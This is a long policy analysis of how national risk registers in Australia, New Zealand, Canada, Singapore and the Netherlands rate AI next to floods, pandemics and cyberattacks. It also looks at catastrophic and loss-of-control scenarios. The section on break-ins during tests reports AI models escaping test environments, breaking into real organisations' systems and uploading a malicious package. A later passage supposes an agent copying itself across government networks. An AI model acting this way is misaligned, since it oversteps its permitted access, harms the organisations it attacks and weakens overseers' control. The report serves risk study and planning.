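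His complaint would also apply to AI. If AI made it twice as easy to plan an attack and the number of plots rose, the real danger would grow, but the level would stay at "probable" until ASIO learned of a specific plan. The Australian scale can hide a driver's influence because its top levels depend on a different kind of evidence, whereas the Dutch scale can do so because its classes are wide.

Burgess also rejected ranking the major threats. He argued that ASIO has to deal with all of them at once and moves its staff as the dangers change. That approach may be reasonable for a security service, which can reassign an investigator within a day, but it is harder for a government deciding whether to spend money over ten years on flood barriers, vaccine factories or AI safety.

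Australian officials have given AI more prominence in a separate document on infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre called AI a "dominant threat multiplier", meaning a driver of other risks, in its 2026 risk review. The review covers energy, water, transport, banking, health and communications, so it is narrower than a national risk assessment.

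The word leaves out the starting risk that AI multiplies. Doubling a 1% chance of an attack on a water company adds one percentage point, while doubling a 30% chance of an attack on a bank adds thirty. To decide where AI matters most, a planner would want to know the starting figure for each sector and how much damage the extra attacks would do.

Mills also reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency recorded more than 1,500 cybersecurity incidents in 2025–26, a fifth more than the year before. AI may account for some of the increase, but better detection, more hackers or more hostile states may also have contributed.

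### AI in New Zealand's risk register

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) keeps the National Risk Register. The public version lists 28 national risks, from earthquakes and volcanic activity to armed conflict and the failure of a major bank. DPMC includes hazards and threats that could do serious immediate or long-term harm and might need action at the national level, so a slow-moving danger can qualify, as it can in Ireland.

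The public list briefly describes each risk and names a "strategic coordination agency" that leads the government's long-term approach to it. The list has no scores. One of its entries mentions AI.

| Entry in the public list | Coordinating agency | Is AI in the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Technological disruption due to adoption or misuse of emerging, critical and sensitive technologies | DPMC | Yes |
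| Major cyber incident | DPMC and the signals intelligence agency (GCSB) | No |
| Foreign interference or espionage | DPMC | No |
| Terrorist attack | DPMC | No |
| Transnational organised crime | Police and Customs | No |
| Failure of a major financial institution or mechanism | The Treasury | No |

The description of technological disruption lists AI first, followed by autonomous systems, biotechnology and quantum technology. DPMC says people might misuse AI, for example to automate cyberattacks or to create or spread disinformation. The entry is close to Ireland's old heading "Disruptive technology", and AI does not appear in any of New Zealand's risk titles.

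Grouping AI with other technologies lets DPMC consider how they combine. A person trying to make a dangerous virus might use AI to plan the work and biotechnology to carry it out, and an assessor with a separate entry for each might see only part of the danger. The disadvantage is that the four technologies could cause very different emergencies. Officials would have to replace encryption across the government if someone used a quantum computer to break it, but they would need to correct disinformation within hours if an AI system was spreading it during an earthquake.

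The examples also overlap with other entries. An automated attack on a hospital network would be both technological disruption and a major cyber incident, and foreign disinformation made with AI would be both technological disruption and foreign interference. A separate AI entry could have caused the same double counting in the Netherlands. Double counting may do less harm in New Zealand, because DPMC coordinates all three entries, one of them jointly, and could decide where to count the damage. The public list doesn't show how it does so.

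The title refers to adoption as well as misuse, so the risk could include accidents, such as a hospital's AI system recommending the wrong doses. But every example in the description, including those about other technologies, is a hostile or deliberate act, and the description does not mention loss of control. New Zealand officials may have considered accidents and loss of control in the classified assessment.

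Most of the other entries link to further information, such as a response plan for space weather or the central bank's regular report on financial stability. The entry on technological disruption has no link, so readers have to search elsewhere to learn what the government is doing about this risk.

### What New Zealand has released

In May 2024, the public page gave a total of 42 national risks, according to a copy kept by the Cabinet Office. The register has since lost a third of its entries. Officials may have dropped some risks and merged others, but the effect on AI is unclear. If they merged several technologies into one entry, they may now assess them together rather than separately.

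A classified register behind the public list contains a detailed profile of each risk. DPMC has refused at least one request for these profiles, arguing that officials need to be able to give frank opinions and that publication could in some cases harm security, defence or foreign relations. The refusal covered every profile, though those for earthquakes and AI may not be equally sensitive.

The classified register probably contains a ranking. DPMC says the first task in New Zealand's risk framework is to "identify and prioritise", and it wants the register to help the government direct limited resources to where they will do the most good. Both would be hard without comparing risks. But the government might compare them by scoring likelihood and impact, sorting them into a few broad priority groups, or having senior officials discuss them, and AI might rank differently under each method.

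In 2018, New Zealand officials began on their own initiative to write a fuller public report on nationally significant risks, called the National Risk Report. It remained a draft, which DPMC (2023) later released in response to an information request and described as historical. Any ratings in it would predate ChatGPT by four years, so they could not show how New Zealand ranks AI today. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, New Zealand researchers who study extreme risks, have long argued for a more open register.

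The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service separately publishes a yearly report on the country's threat environment, which concentrates on violent extremism, foreign interference and espionage. It is unclear how much of the latest edition covers AI, and even a long passage on AI-assisted spying would not show how DPMC rates technological disruption. It is also unclear whether anyone has formally asked DPMC to give AI a separate entry and, if so, how it replied.

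### The same incident in both countries

The Australian and New Zealand lists both match dangers to agencies. The agency on Australia's list coordinates the response once a crisis has begun or is close. New Zealand's strategic coordination agency instead looks after the risk over the longer term, and another agency may manage the emergency. Three hypothetical incidents show what a citizen could work out from each list.

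| Invented incident | Who coordinates the response in Australia? | Who leads long-term strategy in New Zealand? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a tax database | Home Affairs | DPMC, with GCSB if it is a cyber incident |
| Terrorists use AI to help make and release a virus | Home Affairs | DPMC for terrorism and technology; the Ministry of Health for disease |
| A popular AI system gives doctors unsafe advice | The health department, or NEMA by default | Probably DPMC |

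The break-in is the easiest case because it is clear which office would respond in Australia and which departments should have been preparing for it in New Zealand. In the second incident, the virus would keep spreading no matter who released it, so health authorities in both countries would do much of the work, whichever agency was formally in charge.

The unsafe medical advice is harder to classify because the AI system would be working normally, with no intruder or outage, so Australian officials might not see it as a cyber incident. They could treat it as a public health crisis, but PM&C's examples of those are pandemics, disease outbreaks and hazardous materials. New Zealand's entry on technological disruption includes the word "adoption", which would cover such a failure and gives DPMC a reason to think about it in advance. Neither country's list includes an estimate of how likely the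 failure is.

Australians currently know more than New Zealanders do about how their government handles an actual AI incident, because the break-in at Services Australia forced ministers to explain themselves in public. New Zealand's government has said more clearly that AI is a national risk, but the profiles that would show how seriously officials take it compared with an earthquake are classified. It is not publicly known whether Australia's government has made that comparison.

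## How do Canada and Singapore treat AI?

Canada's national risk assessment does not mention AI, but a Canadian government foresight report ranks "Artificial intelligence runs wild" sixth among 35 possible disruptions. Separate offices produced the two documents, using different methods. Singapore's government has linked its foresight work to a national risk register, but the register does not appear to be public, so AI's place in it is unknown.

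### Earthquakes, wildland fires and floods

In May 2023, Public Safety Canada, the department in charge of emergency management, released *The First Public Report of the National Risk Profile*. Its chapters and annexes do not mention AI. Until then, Canada was one of the few OECD countries without a nationwide assessment of disaster risk. The report covers earthquakes, wildland fires and floods, which the department chose because they cost Canadians the most in an average year. A further chapter considers how a pandemic would complicate the response to these disasters.

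Federal experts wrote twelve scenarios and sized them by cost. They started from each hazard's average annual loss, which they put at C$1 billion for earthquakes, C$800 million for fires and C$2.5 billion for floods. They then looked for plausible events that would cost 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 times that amount.

In March and April 2021, 294 people from governments, Indigenous organisations, universities, companies and charities discussed the scenarios in online sessions. They rated the harm to people, the economy, the environment, government and society, while hazard experts supplied the likelihoods. The department multiplied likelihood by average impact to get a score out of 25.

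| Hazard | Scenarios | Smallest and largest loss | Risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 4 | $100 million and $100 billion | 6.0–9.6 |
| Wildland fires | 5 | $80 million and $80 billion | 8.4–16.0 |
| Floods | 3 | $250 million and $25 billion | 5.9–11.5 |

Public Safety Canada classes scores from 6 to 11.9 as medium and scores from 12 to 19.9 as high, so only fires reach the high band.

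The scores are rough. The experts gave the largest fire scenario, an $80 billion disaster in Quebec, a "high" likelihood, which on the department's scale appears to mean at least a 10% chance each year. A 10% yearly chance of losing $80 billion is an expected loss of $8 billion a year, ten times the average annual loss that the department used for all wildland fires. Canada has more than forty years of fire statistics, so a lack of data can hardly explain the mismatch. Because the Canadian government publishes such rough estimates for fires, it would have trouble arguing that estimates for AI are too rough to publish.

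Sizing scenarios by cost works best for hazards that already cause losses every year. Assessors could size a scenario of AI-assisted fraud from police and bank figures, then imagine a year with ten times the losses. They couldn't do the same for an AI system that disables a power grid, because they would have no average year to start from. The department also drops the scenario with a hundred times the losses if a loss that large is historically unlikely. This check makes sense for floods, but it could rule out a severe AI accident just because nothing like it has happened before.

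Canada's practice of rating what drives each risk would suit AI. Participants rated how much climate change, population density and demographic change would raise each risk by 2050, whereas Dutch analysts describe such influences only in words. If Canada assessed a cyberattack in the same way, participants could rate how much AI would raise the risk.

The existing ratings don't distinguish much between drivers, though, since all nine fall between 3.8 and 4.6. Participants rated the effect of climate change on earthquakes (3.9) slightly above the effect of demographic change on fires (3.8). Thawing permafrost and landslides connect the climate to earthquake damage, but an ageing population in remote, fire-prone towns seems at least as serious. If participants had rated AI, it might also have scored about 4 for almost everything.

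In a separate survey, 83 people rated Canada's ability to cope with the scenarios, using a list of 38 emergency capabilities. Restoring critical infrastructure averaged 2.6 out of 5, against a target of 4.5. This shortfall would also matter after an AI accident. The capability closest to stopping a harmful AI system is "security and interdiction", which covers finding and halting threats. The department left a full assessment of it for a later round.

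### The funding ended before the human-made hazards

Public Safety Canada planned to assess a few hazards at a time. It began a second round in autumn 2022, on extreme heat, hurricanes and space weather. Its list of candidates for later rounds contains about twenty headings, from avalanches to terrorist attacks. AI is not among them, although it could contribute to several, including cyberterrorism, biological attacks and infrastructure failures.

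The official catalogue entry, Public Safety Canada's *National risk profile* (2023), describes the reports as a series published every two years. A March 2024 briefing for a parliamentary committee, reproduced in Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), still listed industrial leaks and both malicious and non-malicious threats as subjects for future rounds. But the programme's five years of funding ended on 31 March, and the department failed to obtain more, according to Public Safety Canada's *Internal Audit of the National Risk Profile*. In July 2024, its staff were still working to publish the second round. It is unclear whether they did, or whether another programme has taken over the work.

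Canada has assessed so few hazards that the lack of an AI scenario is weak evidence of what its officials think about AI. In the second round, they looked beyond past losses and chose hazards partly for how much new knowledge assessing them would produce. AI would have done well on that criterion.

The auditors also found that some participants in the first round felt the questions had little to do with their expertise, and that the four-hour sessions didn't always leave time to discuss the drivers. For the second round, the department switched to surveys and tried harder to match questions to people. Poorly matched questions would be a worse problem for AI, so assessing an AI failure in a hospital would need the same care. An engineer might know how the system could fail but not how long a ward can manage without it, while a nurse might know the reverse.

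### Sixth among 35 disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, looks more broadly at what could significantly change Canadian society in the coming years. Its *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) covers 35 possibilities, which the centre's analysts drew from published research, interviews and workshops. About 500 people inside and outside the federal government then assessed them in a survey. The centre describes the respondents as stakeholders, colleagues and foresight experts, but does not say how it chose them or how many knew much about AI.

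The respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each disruption from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and estimated when it could occur. The centre averaged their answers and ranked the disruptions by likelihood and impact combined. It plots the averages on a chart without giving the figures, but lists the top ten disruptions.

| Overall rank | Disruption | Years away | Likelihood rank | Impact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
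| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | Below 10 |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Below 10 |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | 8 | Below 10 | 10 |
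| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 5 | 6 | Below 10 |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 6 | Below 10 | 3 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 6 | Below 10 | 9 |

AI came sixth overall even though it was tenth for likelihood and missed the top ten for impact. The overall ranking combines the two, which favours disruptions that score fairly high on both. World war came first for impact but missed the overall top ten because respondents thought it much less likely. AI's impact score is unpublished, but it must be higher than that of downward social mobility. Respondents considered downward social mobility more likely than AI running wild, yet AI finished ahead of it overall.

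In "Artificial intelligence runs wild", Policy Horizons Canada describes AI developing quickly and spreading everywhere, while society can't keep up and people don't widely understand where and how others are using it. This differs from the loss of control that the title suggests. Policy Horizons Canada adds that competition could encourage developers to cut corners and that regulators could fall behind. The possible results include invasions of privacy, biased decisions, manipulative content and pressure on energy and water supplies. The centre also warns that AI could exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but doesn't say whether a person would be directing it.

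Some respondents may have rated the dramatic title and others the milder description. The description itself combines developments of very different likelihood. In 2024, a respondent could reasonably have thought that AI was certain to spread but that society might still adapt, yet had to give a single rating for both. It would also be hard to tell when the disruption had happened, because the centre sets no threshold for "pervasive" use or for society failing to keep up.

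In the top-ranked disruption, which also involves AI, content made by people and AI floods the internet and other media until almost nobody can tell what is true. Respondents expected this around 2027 and AI running wild at about 2030. They were evidently more worried about one particular effect of AI than about its general spread. The Dutch experts made a similar choice in 2022, when they scored a disinformation campaign with deepfakes but no scenario about AI itself.

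"Homemade bioweapons go viral" is closer to the most severe kinds of AI misuse. In it, individuals can easily make cheap but powerful biological weapons with readily available technology. The description does not mention AI, and the disruption did not rank in the top ten for likelihood, for impact or overall. It was also not among the eight disruptions that Policy Horizons Canada thought deserved more attention than the survey results suggested. The centre warns that people sometimes consider severe events improbable because they find them too hard to imagine.

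The centre also picked seven disruptions and asked respondents which two others each would make more likely. The centre found close links among six disruptions, including AI, cyberattacks and the inability to tell what is true, and warned that they could produce a "perfect storm". It argued that these links make the six even more probable, but this follows only if respondents had ignored the links when they rated likelihood. Someone who rated cyberattacks as likely because of AI had already taken the link into account.

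### Why the survey is not a government risk ranking

The disruptions report plots likelihood against impact, as a risk assessment does, but Policy Horizons Canada states that the report is not a forecast and does not necessarily represent the government's views. Sixth place in the survey reflects the average opinion of about 500 people, and ministers do not have to act on it.

The numbers also mean different things in the two Canadian documents. In the National Risk Profile, a likelihood of 3 means a 1% to 10% chance per year, and an economic impact of 3 means a loss of between 0.04% and 0.4% of national output. In the foresight survey, a 3 is only the middle of the scale, so one respondent might have used it for a 5% chance and another for a 50% chance. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the respondents rated AI's impact 1 and the other half rated it 5, the average would be 3,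 the same as if everyone had chosen 3.

Most of the disruptions, like the Clingendael Institute's futures, are lasting conditions that planners would first have to turn into scenarios. For example, "Society cannot keep up" with AI has no date, location or number of victims. Some people may even welcome some of the disruptions, such as an economic boom in the Canadian North. The ranking is still a useful record of what people in and around the government worried about in 2024, and AI was clearly among their main concerns.

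The centre's later work has concentrated on AI without ranking it against other dangers. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI Policy Considerations* (2025) presents ten insights for decision-makers and examines where AI could cause the biggest and most unexpected disruptions. The centre says this was the first report from a project on the future of AI that involved several departments, and warns in it that technology could develop faster than decision-makers can respond. The centre's *Foresight on AI* (2026) explores AI's future abilities and longer-term risks in four scenarios, which the centre does not regard as predictions. It is unclear whether the centre has repeated its survey of all 35 disruptions, or whether AI would still rank sixth.

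### Singapore's foresight and its risk register

Singapore's government has tried to bring foresight and risk management together. Ng (2013), in *WOG IRM in Singapore*, a set of slides about "whole-of-government integrated risk management", described several connected parts:

- Scenario planning, which the government has built into its annual planning and budget cycles.
- Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, a programme that looks for new threats and opportunities. Agencies work together on a shared technology platform, which is also meant to help with information overload and cognitive biases.
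- The Centre for Strategic Futures, which researches possible futures, experiments with foresight methods and acts as the central point for such work across the government.
- A National Security Risk Register, which the slides show together with issues such as terrorism, pandemics, energy, food security and climate change.

The link between scenarios and budgets may matter most for AI. A Canadian department can read about AI running wild without changing anything. If a Singaporean ministry has to consider scenarios when it plans its spending, it has a regular occasion to ask whether to pay for backup systems or staff who understand AI. But the slides don't show how often such discussions change a budget, and a ministry could treat the exercise as a formality.

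The Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office now leads planning across the government and identifies emerging medium- to long-term issues. It works with other agencies on problems that no single ministry can handle, such as population and climate change. AI would be one of these problems, since the same system could be used in hospitals, schools and banks. It is unclear what priority the group gives to AI risks.

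The register does not appear to be public, and the slides date from nine years before ChatGPT was released. New Zealand also keeps its detailed risk profiles secret, but it publishes a list of national risks, one of which includes AI.

Switzerland's national risk report describes Singapore's risk analysis as based on indicators, but the details do not appear to be public either. An indicator is generally a measurement that officials track over time, such as the number of dengue cases or the amount of water in reservoirs. For AI, officials could count reported accidents or the essential services that depend on the same supplier, and update these figures every month without waiting for experts to agree on a scenario.

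Indicators would be less useful for events that have never happened. A count of AI accidents could stay close to zero until a disaster. The number of services that share a supplier would give an earlier warning, but officials would still need something like a scenario to decide what number was dangerous.

### Haze from abroad

Singapore's response to air pollution in 2013 shows how its crisis organisation might deal with an AI failure. Farmers in Indonesia had burned land for plantations, and the smoke reached hazardous levels in Singapore. The government's Homefront Crisis Executive Group activated a special group for haze, which mobilised volunteers and thousands of public officers from 23 agencies, according to the Civil Service College's *Singapore's Whole-of-Government Approach in Crisis Management*. They helped people who were vulnerable to the smoke or could not easily afford masks,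 while the government looked for a diplomatic solution.

Like haze, the failure of a foreign company's AI system could cause problems at home that begin abroad. Experience with haze would help officials look after the people affected, but it would help less in dealing with the cause, because the source of smoke is easy to see, while engineers might need days to find out why an AI system had failed.

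Singapore also publishes a terrorism threat assessment and a national report on cybersecurity. Like other countries' threat assessments, these are not meant to rank AI against dangers such as haze or a pandemic.

### Has foresight changed the planning?

AI's prominence in Canadian foresight work has not visibly affected the country's national risk assessment. Policy Horizons Canada encourages departments to decide for themselves which disruptions fall within their responsibilities and who should prepare for each one. Irish defence officials, by contrast, check the prime minister's list of strategic risks for possible emergencies. Policy Horizons also published its ranking in the same year that funding for Canada's National Risk Profile ended, so there may have been no later round that could use it.

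Singapore has a clearer route from foresight to planning, at least on paper, because the government connected its horizon scanning, its futures centre and its risk register more than a decade ago. An official who noticed a new danger from AI could raise it through colleagues and a shared system. Outsiders can't see whether anyone has added AI to the register as a result, or whether ministries have spent money on it.

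Canadian officials could make a modest start on assessing AI by adding a forged evacuation order, in the cloned voice of a fire chief, to one of their existing wildfire scenarios. They could then estimate how many more people the order would send into the fire's path. Participants in the National Risk Profile reported that disinformation is common after disasters and can disrupt the response, and the inability to tell truth from falsehood ranked first in the foresight survey.

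## Do any of these assessments contain a catastrophic AI scenario?

None of these governments appears to have published a score for a catastrophic AI scenario. The Dutch security services came closest to discussing one in their December 2024 analysis of AI, and they flatly rejected the most extreme version, the end of humanity. New Zealand and Singapore keep their detailed assessments secret, so officials there may have gone further.

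On the Dutch impact scale, a catastrophe means more than 10,000 deaths or more than €50 billion in costs. AI could do that much harm if someone used it to kill on a large scale, if systems that society depends on failed by accident, or if people lost control of it.

| Catastrophic scenario | Official description | Official score | Official rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse with mass harm | Dutch services: AI might help someone develop chemical or biological weapons | None known that includes AI | None known |
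| Accidental failure of essential systems | Dutch services: vital processes could fail | None known that includes AI | None known |
| Loss of control | Dutch services: one paragraph on how it might happen | None known | Dutch services: a very small chance for now, and certainly not the end of humanity |

A description doesn't always lead to a score, even for familiar hazards. Switzerland, for example, outlines extreme scenarios without scoring them.

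### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV gave a contagious virus as an example of a weapon that AI might help someone develop, but did not estimate how many people it could kill. In 2022 the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid had rated the impact of a new pandemic comparable to COVID-19 as catastrophic, and that of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon three classes lower. A catastrophic misuse scenario would combine these, with a terrorist releasing a virus that spreads like the pandemic. Experts could take much of the impact score from the existing work. They would mainly have to judge how likely such a release was and how much AI increased that likelihood.

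The Dutch government has written more about cyberattacks. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs and climate, told parliament that attackers with advanced AI can find and exploit software flaws much faster and on a larger scale than before. Organisations that still patch software by hand become relatively more vulnerable. Aerdts did not describe a worst case, such as simultaneous attacks on hospitals, water companies and the grid.

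The same letter discusses how the American company Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models worldwide on 12 June 2026, after a US decision on export controls. The Dutch government had no warning. Aerdts expected little damage to Dutch companies, because the United States had since lifted the restrictions and companies still had good alternatives. A hospital that relied on one of these models would have faced much the same problem as after a technical failure, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

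Since August 2026, a Dutch cybersecurity law has required operators of vital infrastructure to plan for such interruptions. Aerdts thinks the operators, not the government, should write exit strategies for the technologies they use. Operators know their own systems best, but forty of them could choose the same fallback supplier, which might not be able to serve them all at once. Only someone who compared the forty plans would notice. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, a 2026 research agenda, calls for better methods to trace harm from one system to the next.

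The Netherlands may already have a scenario about losing access to foreign AI. When MPs asked how the country was preparing for such a loss, Aerdts replied that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its preparations for geopolitical incidents, though it can inform parliament in confidence.

The services named two ways people could lose control of AI. People could leave more and more important decisions to AI systems, or the systems could try to extend their own influence. To score this risk, experts would need a more specific scenario that said which system had escaped, where it was running, what it did and how long people took to stop it. The Canadian foresight survey doesn't supply one either, since "Artificial intelligence runs wild" is mostly about a society that can't keep up with AI.

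### Why the Dutch services ruled out the end of humanity

The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV rejected a catastrophic scenario in their introduction. They wrote that extreme images do not do justice to the facts, and that AI is not the solution to every problem but will "certainly not" mean the end of humanity. They wanted readers to approach the subject with nuance and urgency. They did not justify "certainly" in the introduction, but later chapters contain several reasons to doubt extreme outcomes.

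The services described the AI of 2024 as narrow. It could beat people at particular tasks, but no model matched the full breadth of human intelligence. Chatbots worked from historical data, and the services questioned whether they could produce truly new ideas, let alone have feelings or desires of their own. The services also expected AI to take decades to mature. Some technology entrepreneurs were promising artificial general intelligence soon, but according to the services, most experts agreed that it was *nog maar de vraag* ("it remains to be seen", with a suggestion of doubt) whether it would ever exist.

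For this claim about experts, the services cited a 2021 report by the Dutch government's scientific council and two press articles from 2023, but no survey. The report predates ChatGPT, and the articles were more than a year old by December 2024.

These reasons support a low estimate much better than they support certainty, because experts can be wrong when they doubt that something will ever exist. In their conclusion, the services called the chance that AI would gain control over people very small but did not rule it out. They also noted that generative AI can help develop new AI systems, which makes exponential growth possible. This is hard to reconcile with their expectation that AI would need decades to mature.

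The rejection is also narrower than it seems. An AI disaster could kill a million people, a hundred times the Dutch threshold for a catastrophe, without threatening humanity's survival. It also wouldn't require general intelligence, since a model that was excellent at biology and poor at everything else could still help a terrorist.

Recent evidence has most weakened the doubt that AI can produce new ideas. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same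 month the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The proof is strong evidence that AI can do more than rework old material, though neither result shows that AI could end humanity.

Dutch ministers now write about AI less confidently than the services did. In April 2026, Aerdts (2026) shared experts' concerns that increasingly autonomous AI assistants endanger safety and human control. When parliament asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, Aerdts (2026) answered that AI would outperform many people at more and more tasks, and that its impact would grow gradually but steadily. Sudden accidents can still happen during gradual growth, as they did when air travel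 expanded.

However, the cabinet cited the 2024 analysis again in a paper for the 2025–26 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

### Break-ins during tests

Several incidents in 2026 bear directly on loss of control. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to the Dutch MPs El Boujdaini and Zwinkels (2026), in *AI-modellen die buiten hun testomgeving inbreken bij organisaties*, a configuration error had given the models internet access, and they then broke in on their own initiative.

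Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the company still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

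These break-ins don't fit the Dutch services' premise that the threat comes from the intentions of AI's users. The testers wanted the models to attack simulated targets, and nobody wanted them to attack real companies. But the incidents were not loss of control, since nothing suggests that the developers couldn't stop the models once they knew what was happening. They also did little damage compared with anything on a national risk list.

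An assessor could still learn from these incidents how a worse one might begin. A developer can stop a model only after noticing that something is wrong, and OpenAI took about two months to discover that its model had entered Australian government systems. A scenario could start with the same configuration error, then give the model more time, more skill and access to a company that controls part of the electricity grid.

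El Boujdaini and Zwinkels asked the Dutch government whether any of the victims were Dutch and what such models could mean for national security. They also asked whether it would argue in Europe for a duty to report escapes to a regulator and the organisations affected. It is unclear whether the government has answered. The MPs pointed the government to SandboxEscapeBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure whether models can break out of a closed test environment. Such a test could show assessors how often a model escapes under set conditions, but they would still have to estimate how often those conditions occur outside the laboratory.

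### TNO's study of AI safety

A 2026 study by TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, includes scenarios specifically about AI safety in an English annex. It also covers the rise of AI safety institutes, a market consultation and existing Dutch initiatives. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2026) had pointed out in June that the Netherlands, unlike the United Kingdom and the United States, has no AI safety institute.

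It is unclear what official standing the study has and whether any of its scenarios is catastrophic. TNO belongs to the network that writes the Dutch national risk assessment, but it also does much other research, and its scenarios become part of the assessment only if the network adopts and scores them. TNO's earlier forecast of the country's digital future had a clearer link to government, because a state secretary requested it and reported the results to parliament.

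### Boyd and Wilson's criticism

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson think that leaving out the largest risks is a basic error in national risk assessment. In a March 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, they examined five national assessments and found that each included few or no global catastrophic risks. Norway's assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global effects.

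They also tested how much a ranking depends on choices that readers seldom see. They invented six risks and compared them by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by the probability. They then varied the decision rule and three assumptions: whether to use a challenging scenario or the worst case, whether to look ahead one year or fifty, and whether to discount future harm by 0% or 3% a year. The order of the risks changed in seven of their eight analyses.

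For example, suppose expected deaths from heatwaves stay at 30 a year, while those from AI accidents start at one a year and grow by 12% annually as more services come to depend on AI.

| Assumptions | Heatwaves | AI accidents | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30 | 1 | Heatwaves |
| Fifty years, no discounting | 1,500 | 2,400 | AI accidents |
| Fifty years, discounted by 3% a year | 795 | 743 | Heatwaves |

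The two dangers are the same in every row. At a 3% discount rate, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today, so discounting shrinks a risk that grows over time more than one that stays constant. Heatwaves would also rank far ahead over the five-year horizon of the Dutch scenarios.

Boyd and Wilson also argue that the matrix itself can hide large differences between risks. Two of their invented risks appeared close together in the high-priority corner, although one had twenty times the expected deaths of the other. The Dutch diagram could hide even larger differences, because its top impact class has no upper limit. An event that killed 20,000 people and one that killed a million would both be rated catastrophic.

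They calculate that several existential risks have higher expected harm than everything usually on the list, even if a government looks only one year ahead and counts only people alive today. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley make the related argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They also think democratic governments could not act on an argument that demanded extreme sacrifices from people today.

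Boyd and Wilson want governments to include the largest risks and rank them by expected harm, using scenarios, a time horizon and a discount rate agreed in advance. They found that most governments consult the public little, and that even local authorities are often unaware of the national register. They propose a free online tool that would let experts and citizens change the assumptions and see how the ranking changes. People would debate the assumptions first, then the evidence, and then the priorities.

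European rules give some support for including rare events. According to Boyd and Wilson, the European Commission recommends assessing a risk, however rare, if its likely impact exceeds 0.6% of national income. But under the Commission's 2019 reporting guidelines, governments may leave very unlikely events out of their key risks, so the recommendation has limited force.

### What emergency planners could reply

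An emergency planner could object that ranking risks by expected deaths gives too much influence to probabilities nobody can measure. If AI has a one in a million chance each year of killing all of the roughly 18 million people in the Netherlands, the expected toll is about 18 deaths a year, fewer than a heatwave might cause. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is about 1,800, and AI could top the list. Officials can't use incident records to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

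The objection is serious, and the usual answer to it is only partly convincing. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* points out that risk analysts have worked with poor data on rare events, including nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, for more than fifty years. Analysts can test experts' judgement and give more weight to those who do well. But an expert who accurately predicts next year's cyberattacks may know little about the chance of losing control of AI in ten years.

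But governments accept uncertain estimates for other risks. Swiss analysts put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at one in 80 in 2015 and one in 1,700 in 2020, a twentyfold difference. Kevin Kohler's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* (CSS, 2023) compared nine European countries and found notable differences in how they rated shared dangers such as space weather and pandemics. *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks* sensibly concludes from such uncertainty that no government should base a decision on a risk assessment alone, but that having one makes a government more likely to notice a threat and prepare.

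Planners could also argue that a scenario is useful only if someone can prepare for it. Officials can order vaccines for a pandemic but have no similar way to prepare for the end of humanity. This is a good reason to leave out a scenario in which everyone dies, but a weaker reason to leave out loss of control altogether, because control can fail to different degrees. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes such degrees and offers tools that policymakers can already use. A planner could start with a scenario in which an AI agent copies itself through a network of government offices and takes two weeks to remove. Preparations would include listing who may disconnect which computers and planning how the offices would work without them.

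The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid raises a third difficulty in its advice on using the 2022 results. It considers it natural to try to make the threats with the greatest impact as unlikely as possible, but asks how much of this is within the country's power and whether the added safety justifies the cost. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the Netherlands can do little by itself to prevent an accident in one of their laboratories, though it could still limit the damage at home. The network also scored the break-up of NATO, which the Dutch government can't prevent alone either.

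### Pandemics and nuclear war

The example of pandemics partly supports both sides. Governments have long included pandemics in their assessments, even though a virus can emerge in a country they have no influence over. But planners know a good deal about how to respond, from closing schools to adding hospital beds, and they can estimate the likelihood of a pandemic from earlier outbreaks, whereas they have no such record for AI.

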